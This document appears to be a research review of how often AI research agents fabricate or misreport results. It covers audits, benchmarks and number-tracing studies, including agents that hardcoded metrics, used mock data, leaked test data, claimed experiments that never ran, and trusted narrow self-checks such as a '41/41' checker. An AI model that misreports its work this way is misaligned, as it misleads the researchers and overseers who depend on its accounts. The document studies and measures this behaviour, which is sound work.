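FABSCORE defines fabrication broadly. If the classifier really scored 0.8714 but the code lacked the new training method, FABSCORE would still count the result as fabricated. It would also count a real number that the paper attributes to the wrong model, a case the agent's instructions mention. The rates below are therefore closer to rates of unsupported results than of invented numbers.

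The hardcoded success rate of 0.85 described earlier, from a submission to the Agents4Science conference, shows why the agent reads the code before running it. The paper reported success in 85.5 percent of episodes. Anyone who ran its evaluation script would have got similar numbers, with a realistic spread, and might have concluded that the result was reproducible. But the code shows that the metric was not based on any episodes, and FABSCORE labelled it an experiment fabrication.

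Another submission to the conference claimed a relative improvement of 15 to 30 percent over older methods on real datasets. The repository contained no such comparison, but it had a hardcoded list of scores and a comment about creating synthetic data "for demonstration". This claim had problems with both its data and its procedure, so under the priority rule it counts as data fabrication.

The instructions forbid the agent to call a result fabricated merely because code is missing. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on a different submission shows why automated auditors need such limits. The auditor, also Claude Code, rated the submission high-risk, partly because its authors had stored all their results on an external site. That was a fair reason to call the results unverifiable. But the auditor also listed as a critical problem that the code used nonexistent models, including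 GPT-5 and o3, which both existed. FABSCORE treats a nonexistent model as grounds for a fabrication verdict, so the same mistake would produce a false positive. Such mistakes seem to be rare, since human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications they checked.

### Rates by source

The 144 papers came from three automated systems and one conference. Two of the systems, The AI Scientist and MLR-Agent, were also in the earlier tests. The third, FARS, is a 2026 system from the company Analemma that runs separate agents for ideas, planning, experiments and writing. The conference, Agents4Science, was held online in October 2025 and required each paper to have an AI system as its main author. Chen and colleagues took all 27 accepted conference submissions that came with code and sampled 27 rejected ones to match.

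| Source | Papers | Claims | Fabricated claims | Papers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 13.9% (about 177) | 13 (43.3%) |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 50.9% (about 270) | 15 (50.0%) |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 0.4% (about 5) | 3 (10.0%) |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 11.7% (about 285) | 16 (59.3%) |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 53.6% (about 743) | 22 (81.5%) |

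Only the first three rows describe systems that worked without people. Humans took part in the Agents4Science papers, though their role probably varied by paper. The often-quoted finding that 38 of 54 real conference submissions (over 70 percent) contain fabrications is therefore not a rate for autonomous systems. It does show that human involvement was not enough to keep unsupported results out.

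Chen and colleagues write that MLR-Agent has the highest claim-level rate. It does among the three automated systems, but in their own figure the rejected submissions have a higher rate, 53.6 percent against MLR-Agent's 50.9 percent. Their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference repeats the headline numbers without resolving this discrepancy.

The 13 affected papers out of 30 give a firmer estimate for The AI Scientist than the four out of seven from the Siegen test, although the two are compatible. The 95 percent confidence interval is still wide, from about 25 to 63 percent. For FARS, it is about 2 to 27 percent.

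Affected MLR-Agent papers contain far more fabricated results than affected FARS papers, a difference the paper-level rates don't show. An average MLR-Agent paper reports about 18 results, and the 15 affected papers contain an average of 18 fabricated results each, so most of the results in those papers must be fabricated. If the same number of fabricated results had been scattered at random, practically all 30 papers would have had at least one, yet half had none. One would expect this clustering if a single failed experiment or mock dataset supplied the numbers for a whole paper. The three affected FARS papers contain only about two fabricated results each. A reader who finds one bad number in an MLR-Agent paper therefore has good reason to distrust the rest, whereas in a FARS paper it may be an isolated error.

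FABSCORE classed 12 percent of the claims in accepted submissions as fabricated, compared with 54 percent in rejected ones. This gap is harder to interpret because 68.5 percent of the claims in accepted submissions were unverifiable, compared with 16.5 percent in rejected ones. Among the verifiable claims, the fabrication rates are 37 and 64 percent, so rejected submissions still do worse, but by much less.

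The sources also differ in their models, topics and working methods, so the table cannot show why one rate is lower than another. Chen and colleagues suggest that The AI Scientist benefited from its fixed datasets and code templates, while MLR-Agent had to build everything from scratch. This is plausible because The AI Scientist's claim-level rate was about a quarter of MLR-Agent's, even though its language models were mostly older. Testing the explanation would require running one system with and without a template.

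### Why 21.2 percent describes no single system

The headline figure from FABSCORE is a claim-level rate of 21.2 percent, or 1,479 fabricated results among 6,978. It comes from adding up all five sources:

(177 + 270 + 5 + 285 + 743) / 6,978 ≈ 1,480 / 6,978 ≈ 21.2 percent

The rejected submissions contain 743 of the fabricated results, about half the total, but only a fifth of the claims. The two Agents4Science groups together contain nearly 70 percent of the fabricated results. The average therefore depends heavily on papers that people helped to produce and a conference rejected.

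The average depends on which papers are included and how they are weighted. Leaving out the rejected submissions lowers the rate to 13 percent. Giving each of the five sources equal weight, however many results its papers report, raises it to 26 percent. For the three fully automated systems alone, the pooled rates are 14 percent of claims and 34 percent of papers, but even this group includes one system at 0.4 percent and another at 51 percent.

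The 21 percent figure correctly describes this collection, but none of the five sources has a rate near it, so it is a poor guide to the next paper from any particular system.

### A second audit of FARS

Thirty papers is a small sample for measuring a low fabrication rate, but the developers of FARS ran a larger audit of their own system. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a public run in which the system wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 per paper. Volunteer reviewers, most of them PhD students, had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw output. They returned 282 valid reviews covering 140 papers.

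The reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers, or 27.9 percent. That figure covers eight kinds of problem, including nonexistent citations, mathematical errors and contradictions within the paper, so it isn't directly comparable to FABSCORE's 10 percent. Reviewers mentioned fabricated results in 21 reviews, and in 16 of those they also recorded a formal violation.

These are counts of reviews, and a paper could have up to three. The 21 reviews could therefore cover between seven and 21 of the 140 papers, or 5 to 15 percent. FABSCORE's 10 percent is in the middle of that range, so the two audits are roughly consistent on fabricated results.

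The volunteer reviews and FABSCORE agree less well on methods. In 22 reviews, the volunteers reported that FARS had hallucinated methods or baselines (the older methods a paper uses for comparison). FABSCORE would count many such cases as experiment fabrication, but it found none in its 30 papers. Its sample may have missed them. FABSCORE also checks only numbers and figures, so it can overlook an invented component that has no result of its own. Or some reviewers may have been wrong, or the language model Tang and colleagues used to sort the comments may have misclassified them.

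The rates from the developers' audit also have weaknesses. Forty-five of the papers had only one reviewer, which makes missed problems more likely, and two of the developers are among the named reviewers. Still, the developers published figures that reflect badly on their system, and they released the papers and nearly all of the reviews, so others can check the results.

Several features of FARS could explain why it invents so few numbers. Its designers stored common datasets and pretrained models locally, which prevents the failed downloads that often lead to fabrication. The system screens out ideas that need human annotation or exceed a fixed computing budget. If an experiment contradicts the hypothesis, FARS can write the paper as a negative result, so the agent can finish without inventing data. Before the paper is written, another agent links each central claim to the experiments and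 files that support it, and the system later checks the manuscript's numbers against those files. Tang and colleagues did not switch off any of these features to measure its effect.

### Improved code with few hardcoded results

AutoSOTA starts much further along than the other systems, because it takes a recent AI paper with working code and tries to improve the result. Its developers released 188 repositories, nearly all of which include a report written by the system. Shen and colleagues audited them by hand to create a reference standard for their auditing tool, ReAgent.

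The researchers first excluded 92 repositories that they could not assess: 79 lacked a dataset or a trained model, ten lacked source code and three lacked the report. Three Claude models then flagged possible problems in the other 96, and three of the researchers checked every flagged problem. The researchers also inspected repositories where the models had found nothing.

Of the 96 repositories, 28 (29 percent) had at least one inconsistency that was visible without running the code. The most common type, with ten cases, was code that implemented a substantially different algorithm from the one in the report. In one example, the system was estimating how much a treatment helps each person. It reported that error fell from 0.1829 to 0.1539 because of a new input, the estimated chance that a person receives the treatment. The code used a different technique, a single model that takes the treatment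 itself as one of its inputs.

Seven cases involved leakage, meaning that test data or answers had influenced training or tuning. Only one involved a hardcoded result, and none involved a fabricated dataset. Six fell into an "other" category that included missing dependencies and exposed passwords or keys. The remaining categories total 27 cases, so at least one of the 28 repositories had only problems from the "other" category. The 29 percent figure therefore probably overstates slightly how often a report and its code disagree.

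AutoSOTA has less need than MLR-Agent to make up a number, because the original researchers have already written the code that loads the data, trains the model and prints the score. The agent can change one component, rerun the code and get a real result. But its task is to improve that result, which creates an incentive to let test data influence the model or to keep changing the method without updating the description. The most common faults that Shen and colleagues found fit this pattern.

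The selection of repositories probably contributed too. A missing dataset is a common reason for an agent to generate a mock one, and Shen and colleagues excluded 79 repositories because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. If AutoSOTA ever used mock data, those repositories are a likely place to find it. They acknowledge that their rates apply only to the repositories they could audit.

They also tried to reproduce the reported scores and succeeded for 33 of the 96 repositories. Of those 33, eight (24 percent) had code that did not match the report. Of the 63 whose scores did not reproduce, 20 (32 percent) had some kind of inconsistency. The samples are too small to clearly distinguish the two rates, so reproducing a score is weak evidence that the code implements the method in the report.

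An audit in *ScientistOne* found a similar pattern. In 25 papers by several systems, it found 95 cases where the code did not match the method described in the paper. In 49 cases, a component was missing, incomplete or broken, and in 37 the code used a different class of algorithm. Only nine were classified as deceptive or dummy code. In five of those, the code raised its score without solving the task. For example, one program was supposed to find a good order for the columns of a table but returned an empty list and rearranged the values internally.

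### Three agents with the same instructions

The sources in FABSCORE differ in almost every respect. For a cleaner comparison, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents the same short guidelines, topics and hardware in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in total. Two of the researchers then jointly compared every paper with its artifacts.

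They recorded a mismatch if the paper's numbers differed from the result files or logs, its settings differed from the configuration, or it described components missing from the code. This definition is about as broad as FABSCORE's.

| Agent | Papers with a mismatch | Papers with too little evidence | Experiments planned | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 41% | 5.7 | 6.8 |
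| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 26% | 10.6 | 13.0 |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 82% | 13.2 | 4.1 |

With 39 papers per agent, these mismatch rates correspond to 2, 12 and 30 papers. Kimi Code invented results in some papers and in others reported baselines it had never run. Claude Code occasionally fabricated results when its experiments failed.

Zhang and colleagues connect Kimi Code's record to its habit of planning more than it carries out. It planned the most experiments but finished fastest, which left at most about 19 minutes for each planned experiment. Time per planned experiment cannot explain the gap between Codex and Claude Code, since both had a little over 70 minutes.

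A more likely explanation is that Codex often presented its papers as pilot or feasibility studies, which make fewer ambitious claims for the experiments to support. But Zhang and colleagues judged 41 percent of its papers underpowered, for example because they used one small dataset where readers would expect several. Research can therefore be weak even when the rate of mismatches is low, and none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference.

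### A rate from manuscripts alone

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of check. It gave six systems structured summaries of eight outstanding papers from the 2025 ICML conference and collected 45 manuscripts. Eight were too short to review, and automated reviewers accepted ten of the remaining 37. Human experts assessed those ten, with three reviews planned for each. They reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59 percent of their evaluations, which is not the share of papers containing fabricated results.

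*RECLAIM* correctly summarizes this figure as a share of reviews, not of papers. It cannot be a share of ten papers, and it doesn't quite fit 30 reviews either, since 17 of 30 is 57 percent and 18 of 30 is 60 percent, so the number of completed reviews may have differed slightly from the plan. The ten papers are also a selected group, because they had already passed an automated review.

Gaddipati and colleagues did not check the experiments behind the manuscripts, so their figure rests on what reviewers found suspicious. The results for individual systems show how much this can mislead. Reviewers reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 100 percent of evaluations for AI Researcher, which had only one paper in the group, 67 percent for Tiny Scientist, 59 percent for Agent Laboratory and 33 percent for CycleResearcher. CycleResearcher had the lowest rate even though it is the only one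 of the six systems that runs no experiments, so any new experimental result in its papers is fabricated.

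## Do the strongest agents of 2026 still misreport their work?

Lee and colleagues tested nine agents that counted as frontier in August 2026 on their benchmark of follow-up studies, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed the integrity check. Six agents failed on all 15 of their papers, while OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra passed on 11. An old language model, a failed dataset download or a lack of time could explain many of the unsupported results described so far. The benchmark removed most of these explanations by testing recent agents, supplying the data and code, and setting no time limit. It also stated the rules of conduct in advance.

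### Fifteen directions from working scientists

Ten scientists supplied 15 research directions that follow on from their own papers. Nearly all the papers come from US Department of Energy national laboratories, in fields ranging from plasma physics to materials science. Each direction was unpublished, and the scientist who supplied it thought a good study of it would merit publication. About half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Others have a target, such as reconstructing an unknown function from fewer measurements than two existing strategies need.

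Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, drafted a task specification and two lists of grading criteria for each direction. The scientists then corrected the drafts line by line, making 112 edits. One list covers the science, namely whether the required files are there and the results meet the scientist's standard. The other covers integrity. The specification states every condition in both lists, so an agent can't fail because of a hidden rule.

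The integrity rules cover more than invented numbers. In a problem about simulating plasma waves on a quantum chip, the agent must record its model and error tolerance in a time-stamped plan before it starts the validation runs. It must report every value in its planned sweep and take the baseline from its own logged runs. It may refine settings later if it discloses this in the paper. In another problem, about neural networks that solve physics equations, the rules penalize undisclosed changes to the network's architecture. They also penalize disclosed changes if the agent never tested what they contributed, so an agent can fail the integrity check without hiding anything.

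The agents had ample resources. Each agent had eight H200 graphics processors for six of the papers and a 32-thread server for the others. All could search the internet. When an agent ended its session, the researchers relaunched it in the same workspace and had it assess the state of its work. They allowed up to five such rounds and stopped early if the agent judged its submission complete. The 135 submissions took 1,943 hours to produce, or about 14 hours each.

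GPT-6-Astra then graded each submission four times, and a criterion counted as met only if at least three of the four gradings agreed it was met. The benchmark's top-scoring agent runs on the same model, which could have biased the grading in that agent's favor. Lee and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge, but its integrity verdicts varied more between repeated gradings.

### Which agents failed, and how

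The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions passed the integrity check, and how many the researchers flagged for the three most common faults.

| Agent | Met all integrity criteria | Met at least 90% | Paper-code mismatch | Numbers contradict the evidence | False claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
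| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| All 135 | 21 | 31 | 90 | 85 | 68 |

These counts are the number of submissions with each fault, and one submission can have several. The failing submissions have between two and three flags each on average. Less common faults were the use of held-out test data during development (23 submissions), misleading comparisons or conclusions (21) and misreported baseline results (15).

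Only two submissions presented hardcoded results as computed ones, one from Kimi-K3 and one from GLM-5.3. That is a large change from early 2025, when Claude Code relied on synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten *MLR-Bench* tasks. As with FARS, the set-up probably explains part of the change, since the agents had the datasets from the start. The categories being compared are also not identical.

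Half of the submissions contained false claims of completed work, the category closest to never-run experiments. Even more contained contradictory numbers, but telling whether a number was invented or copied from the wrong run requires a claim-by-claim check.

GPT-6-Astra did much better, with no flags for paper-code mismatches or contradictory numbers in any of its submissions. Its four failed papers received only two flags, one for a false claim of completed work and one for using held-out data, so at least two of the failures fall outside the researchers' seven categories. This may be because a criterion also counted as failed when the four gradings split evenly. The sample is only fifteen papers, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the agent's pass rate runs from about 45 to 92 percent. Still, if the judge was not biased toward its own model, the strongest agent in this test rarely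 misreported its work.

Better research did not always come with better reporting. Claude Opus 5 met 67 percent of the scientific criteria, up from 60 percent for Opus 4.8, but the share of integrity criteria met fell from 65 to 60 percent. Opus 5.5 then met 90 percent of the integrity criteria.

### All the criteria, or nine in ten

Meeting every criterion is harder when the checklist is long, just as a paper with more results is more likely to contain an unsupported one. Lee and colleagues also report how many submissions met at least 90 percent of the criteria.

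Under that rule, the number of passes rises from 21 to 31. Claude Opus 5.5 gains the most, going from four to nine, so five of its 11 failures were near misses. The other six agents that failed everywhere still do. On average they met only 54 to 67 percent of the integrity criteria, so a single unlucky miss does not explain their results.

The 90 percent rule also has a weakness, because it gives every criterion the same weight, and the one missed criterion could concern anything from a missing timestamp to the paper's main result.

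Results were worse on the science. Of the 135 submissions, only one, by GPT-6-Astra, contained everything the specification required, and none fully met the scientist's standard. In 128, required files or records, including training logs and the time-stamped plans, were missing or inadequate.

More time would probably not have helped. When Lee and colleagues compared different agents on the same paper, the longer runs tended to meet fewer integrity criteria, mostly because the slowest agents were also among the weakest. Somers' D, the share of pairs in which the longer run did better minus the share in which it did worse, was −0.31. Across the papers of a single agent, it was −0.02, which is practically no association.

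### How a checker reported 41 out of 41

A run by Claude Fable 5 illustrates how an agent can come to believe that it has finished work it never started.

1. The agent planned to test four families of kernels (a kind of mathematical function) at two settings, *n_k* = 6 and *n_k* = 7.
2. It wrote a launcher, the script that starts the experiments. The launcher's list included the four families only at *n_k* = 7.
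3. It then wrote a second script to check that every experiment had finished. This checker took its list of expected runs from the launcher, not from the plan.
4. All the runs on the list finished, and the checker reported "41/41" with no missing outputs.
5. In later reviews of its work, the agent relied on the checker and did not go back to the plan. The four experiments at *n_k* = 6 never ran.

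If the paper describes the original plan as carried out, it reports four experiments that were never run, even if all 41 completed runs are sound. An auditor who opened the 41 logs would find nothing wrong with them, and would have to compare them with the plan to find the mistake.

Lee and colleagues call this lenient self-verification, meaning an agent treats a limited check as proof of a broader requirement. They looked for it and two other behaviors in a random sample of 64 trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Claude Opus 5 made the initial 192 judgments, and three of the researchers checked each one. They agreed at once on 156 and settled the other 36 by discussion.

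Lenient self-verification appeared in 58 of the 64 trajectories. In 34, the agent noticed an unmet requirement but documented it or worked around it instead of fixing it, which the researchers call insufficient backtracking. In 21, the agent cut back the required work without permission. The published list of trajectories covers seven agents and leaves out GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so these counts don't describe two of the three best performers.

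In the same list, all six trajectories without lenient self-verification belong to GPT-5.6-Sol, which had 12 in the sample. The other six agents showed the habit in all 52 of theirs. GPT-5.6-Sol is also the only one of the seven to pass the integrity check on any paper. The researchers do not discuss this pattern, and with so few agents it is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that weak checking leads to false reports.

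The agents often ran extensive checks that still missed substantive errors. In a study of molecular energies, Claude Opus 4.8 searched its manuscript for typesetting errors, placeholder words and outdated phrases, found none and reported that every check had passed. More than 300 steps later, it found that the paper described 27 features while the table listed 17. It corrected the table and later wrote that reading the text from start to finish had turned up nine substantive errors that its searches could not catch.

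Insufficient backtracking differs from misreporting, because an agent can give up on a goal and report this accurately. In one materials study, GPT-5.6-Sol found that its method missed its data-efficiency target and did worse than the existing method on all three additional metals. It wrote the paper around those results and reported the shortfalls.

### Two rejected papers with no misrepresented experiments

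Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, reached a much more favorable conclusion about honesty. In their method, which they call shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote that paper grade the agent's output as if reviewing for a conference. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem.

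The researchers chose two submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about whether changing a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was about building an alarm that detects when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, a separate budget for graphics processors and full internet access. The six days included a one-day extension that the researchers granted because the drafts did not yet meet the agents' own standard.

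The original authors rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6. They criticized the papers for poorly justified experiments and dense writing. The author who graded the alarm paper objected that it concluded from the failure of a few signals that no such signal could work, but called the paper's honesty "commendable" and praised its account of its limitations.

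Kirgis and colleagues then read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had committed. They found no evidence that either agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments or data to make its conclusions more compelling. If anything, the papers became less impressive over time. In the personality study, the agent gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. In the other study, a replication seemed to turn a negative finding into a positive one, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

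The same model produced false reports in this experiment too. The main agent delegated work to subagents, and the researchers found five cases in which a subagent hallucinated or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check this work, and it caught all five before the final draft.

Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a much larger experiment that also relied on agents' corrections. For twelve weeks, 936 agents, about two-thirds of them running on Claude models, shared a preprint server and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication. The corrections are encouraging, but they also show how often the first version was wrong.

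Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm study with GPT-5.6-Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days and again made no novel contribution. But it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding without inventing a positive one.

### Why Claude Opus 4.8 failed one check and passed the other

Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 of its papers in the benchmark, but Kirgis and colleagues found nothing misrepresented in either of the model's two papers in their study. Chance is an unlikely explanation. With 15 failures out of 15, the true failure rate could plausibly be as low as 78 percent, but even at that rate, two papers would both be clean only about 5 percent of the time. The two studies probably measured different things or tested the model under different conditions.

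Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented work that made a conclusion more attractive, while Lee and colleagues counted any breach of the stated rules, whether or not it helped the paper. Two of the trajectories they published show how widely these definitions differ.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 was testing strategies for choosing measurements, and the specification required ten repetitions with different random seeds. One of the comparison strategies was a fixed grid, which gives the same result every time, so the agent ran it once for each test function. It then recorded that every main method had ten seeds. This was false, but nine more runs of the grid would not have changed the result. Lee and colleagues write that the case is not evidence of fictitious runs.

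In the other trajectory, the agent had to run a quantum algorithm on four benchmarks with two hardware layouts, for eight combinations in total. It ran six. For the other two, it argued that its method would produce the same circuit as a simpler method and copied that method's numbers. It explained this in its log of attempts, and the copied numbers may well be right, since the two methods had matched in the cases it ran on the same layout. But its final checklist marked all eight combinations as passed, although the script behind that check had examined only four.

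An auditor looking for deception would not have objected to either case. But differences in definition probably do not explain everything. Lee and colleagues flagged 12 of the 15 Claude Opus 4.8 papers for numbers that contradict the evidence, and nine for false claims of completed work. Some of these problems may be as harmless as the missing grid runs, but the counts do not show how many.

The tasks also created different opportunities for error. The specification for one materials problem requires a curve with 19 points, at every 5 percent step from 5 to 95 percent of the training data, and ten random draws at each point. Each curve takes 190 fits, and the agent has to repeat the process for at least one more metal. If it skips some of this work and still describes the protocol as complete, it has made a false claim. In the shadow evaluations, the agents mostly chose their own experiments.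 When a hypothesis failed, they could drop it and write a paper about the failure, and both agents did.

A fixed target may also encourage overclaiming. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents try to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the model has never seen. The best attempts achieved only 15 percent of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. In their subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", Owen and Bye warn against taking an agent's own account of its success at face value. Because the human technique's gains are known, an inflated claim is easier to spot here than in an open-ended study.

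Finally, the two groups checked the work differently. Lee and colleagues had a model answer a fixed list of questions about every submission four times. Kirgis and colleagues had people read the records of two long runs for signs of misconduct. Human readers can better judge whether a discrepancy matters, but they can easily miss a table that disagrees with a configuration file.

The review of the alarm paper contains a possible example. The reviewer noticed that the main text described a statistical test for triggering the alarm, while an appendix described a simple threshold, and asked which had produced the results table. If both passages refer to the same detector, at least one does not match the code. That could be enough to fail the paper under the benchmark's rules.

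Researchers should be able to find out which explanation matters most. Kirgis and colleagues have released the agent's files for the personality study, whose original paper is now public. Researchers could write integrity criteria for the study in the style of Lee and colleagues and run the same judge. If the paper failed, the difference would lie mainly in the definitions and the checking. If it passed, the more likely explanation would be that Claude Opus 4.8 reports its work more accurately when it can choose its own experiments and has to double-check the results.

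## Are unsupported numbers invented, or real numbers in the wrong place?

Lee and colleagues flagged 85 of their 135 benchmark submissions for numbers that contradict the recorded evidence. An agent may have made up such a number, or it may have measured the number in one experiment and reported it for another. The benchmark's release includes the files from every run, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues could look for where individual numbers came from. They concluded that most unsupported numbers are real values in the wrong place. They are probably right, but the evidence is weaker than one would think from their headline figure.

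### Which integrity criteria the papers failed

Alfaqeeh and colleagues started with the LLM judge's verdicts on individual integrity criteria. The judge graded each submission four times, and combining these gradings gave 2,376 verdicts, of which 469 were failures. The failure rate depended heavily on what the criterion was about.

| Subject of the criterion | Verdicts that were failures |
|---|---|
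| Match between paper and code | 52% |
| Traceability of reported numbers | 38% |
| Disclosure of what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| Keeping to the method stated in advance | 27% |
| Claims about what the agent executed | 26% |
| Honest baselines | 8% |
| Selective reporting | 5% |
| Hardcoded values | 1% |
| Use of external code | 1% |

These are shares of criteria, not of papers. Most of the failures are mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. Failures on the criteria aimed at outright cheating were rare.

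Some of the discrepancies described in the judge's written justifications are small. One paper reports 400 training epochs (passes through the data), but the logs show 320. Another claims ten random seeds when the agent ran nine. A third describes an "identical schedule" for conditions that had different schedules. A fourth describes a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applies.

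The agents also differed widely in how often they failed the criteria on whether the paper matches the code. GPT-6-Astra failed none of them, GPT-5.6-Sol failed 16 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28 percent, and the other six agents failed between 56 and 84 percent.

### Where 53 unsupported numbers came from

A failed criterion doesn't show where a wrong number came from, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers by hand from a sample of 18 submissions, one of which had no numbers to extract. For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding sentence or table cell and the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could also open other files.

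Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, the annotators traced 158 to a recorded result for the quantity that the paper described. The other 53 were unsupported. Of these, 47 appeared in the files only as something else, such as the result of a different run. For the other six, the annotators found no supporting entry at all.

Before weighting, 89 percent of the unsupported numbers therefore had a wrong source. Weighting lowers this share to 81 percent. It is necessary because the researchers deliberately included many numbers that their software had already traced. The study's weighted figures imply that between a quarter and a third of all the numbers in the sampled papers were unsupported. The raw count of 53 out of 211 can't be used to estimate that rate because of the same deliberate sampling.

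The wrong sources fall into a few recurring patterns.

| Mistake | What the paper reports | What the files contain |
|---|---|---|
| A standard deviation given as a mean | An average error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder, the part of a network that processes its input | 0.0453, the standard deviation in a different ablation run |
| A baseline's score credited to the new method | A fidelity of 0.9992 (how closely a quantum state matches its target) | 0.99920, from the unconstrained baseline |
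| One seed given as an average | A mean error over three seeds | The error for a single seed |
| The wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control that uses raw input | 0.1437, from a version with a learned encoder |
| An unrelated line | A 1.57-fold increase in CNOT gates, a basic quantum operation | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| A setting given as a result | An encoder result of 0.1000 | A value in a training configuration |

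The first four mistakes look like slips a person might make when copying from a crowded spreadsheet, but the last two are harder to explain that way. An agent is unlikely to have looked for a gate count in a timing log, so the matching digits are probably a coincidence and the number's real origin is unknown. The annotators still counted such cases as wrong-source numbers because the value was in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few cases involve unrelated lines, but they don't give a count for each pattern.

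Some of the six numbers without a source are quoted from earlier literature, and others seem to be values that the agent calculated while writing and never saved. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore do not classify any of the six as fabricated.

### Why finding a number in the files proves little

Searching the agent's files for each reported number is not a reliable way to audit a paper, because a matching number may belong to a different result. One paper in the study reports that an entropy rises to 0.8749 bits, and a results file contains 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", the quantity the paper describes. The 0.1000 from the table above is even easier to find, occurring 24 times in the files, but none of those entries is the result in the paper.

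The search accepted 87 percent of the numbers labelled unsupported in one sample and 95 percent in the other, mainly because an agent's files contain thousands of values. Alfaqeeh and colleagues showed this by making small changes to real numbers, for example from 0.4583 to 0.4590, and finding that about 87 percent of the changed numbers also occurred somewhere in the files.

Their own checker also compares words. It finds every entry that rounds to the reported number, then scores each entry by how many words its name and file path share with the text around the number. It repeats this for ten slightly altered versions of the number, and certifies the original only if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than those of all ten altered versions. The entropy value scored 0.38 and passed. The best match for 0.1000 scored 0.11, so 0.1000 failed.

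The researchers also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same evidence the annotators had seen. The table compares the three methods on the 211 labelled numbers.

| Method | Supported numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 100% | 94% |
| Language model | 95% | 36% |
| Checker | 49% | 13% |

Annotators could trace many of the numbers that the checker did not certify, 57 percent in one sample and 72 percent in the other. The checker would miss more traceable numbers in a representative sample, where it certifies only about a third of them. Its failure to certify a number is therefore not evidence that the number is false.

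The test with altered numbers also casts doubt on the 81 percent figure. If an agent invents a number, the same digits will probably occur somewhere in its files by chance, and an annotator may then label the number as having a wrong source. The checker ignores bulk data, such as long lists of raw values, to reduce such coincidences, but 72 percent of the altered numbers still match something. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 48 have a match, almost exactly as many as the annotators labelled as wrong-source.

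These figures allow a rough estimate of how many of the 53 numbers were invented:

- If all 53 were invented and matched as often as the altered numbers, about 15 would have no match (28 percent of 53). Only five have none, so coincidence alone is an unlikely explanation.
- If the five without a match were all invented, and they represent 28 percent of the invented numbers, the total would be about 18 (5 / 0.28), or a third of the 53.

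This estimate is based on only five numbers, and including bulk data in the same calculation gives about 24. Misplaced numbers probably still outnumber invented ones, but not necessarily by four to one.

### Large differences between agents

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on every submission they could process, excluding some of the largest. The 99 submissions they checked contained 14,577 numbers.

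| Agent | Papers checked | Numbers per paper | Certified by the checker | Found in no result file | Traceability criteria failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 4 | 28 | 76% | 0.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7 | 104 | 63% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 15 | 130 | 17% | 6.1% | 58% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 159 | 17% | 5.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 151 | 14% | 1.0% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 236 | 12% | 4.5% | 58% |
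| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 140 | 9% | 6.6% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 104 | 8% | 4.3% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 179 | 8% | 3.2% | 56% |

The two OpenAI agents do far better than the rest, although the figure for GPT-6-Astra comes from only four papers. Those papers also report few numbers, so there are fewer to get wrong.

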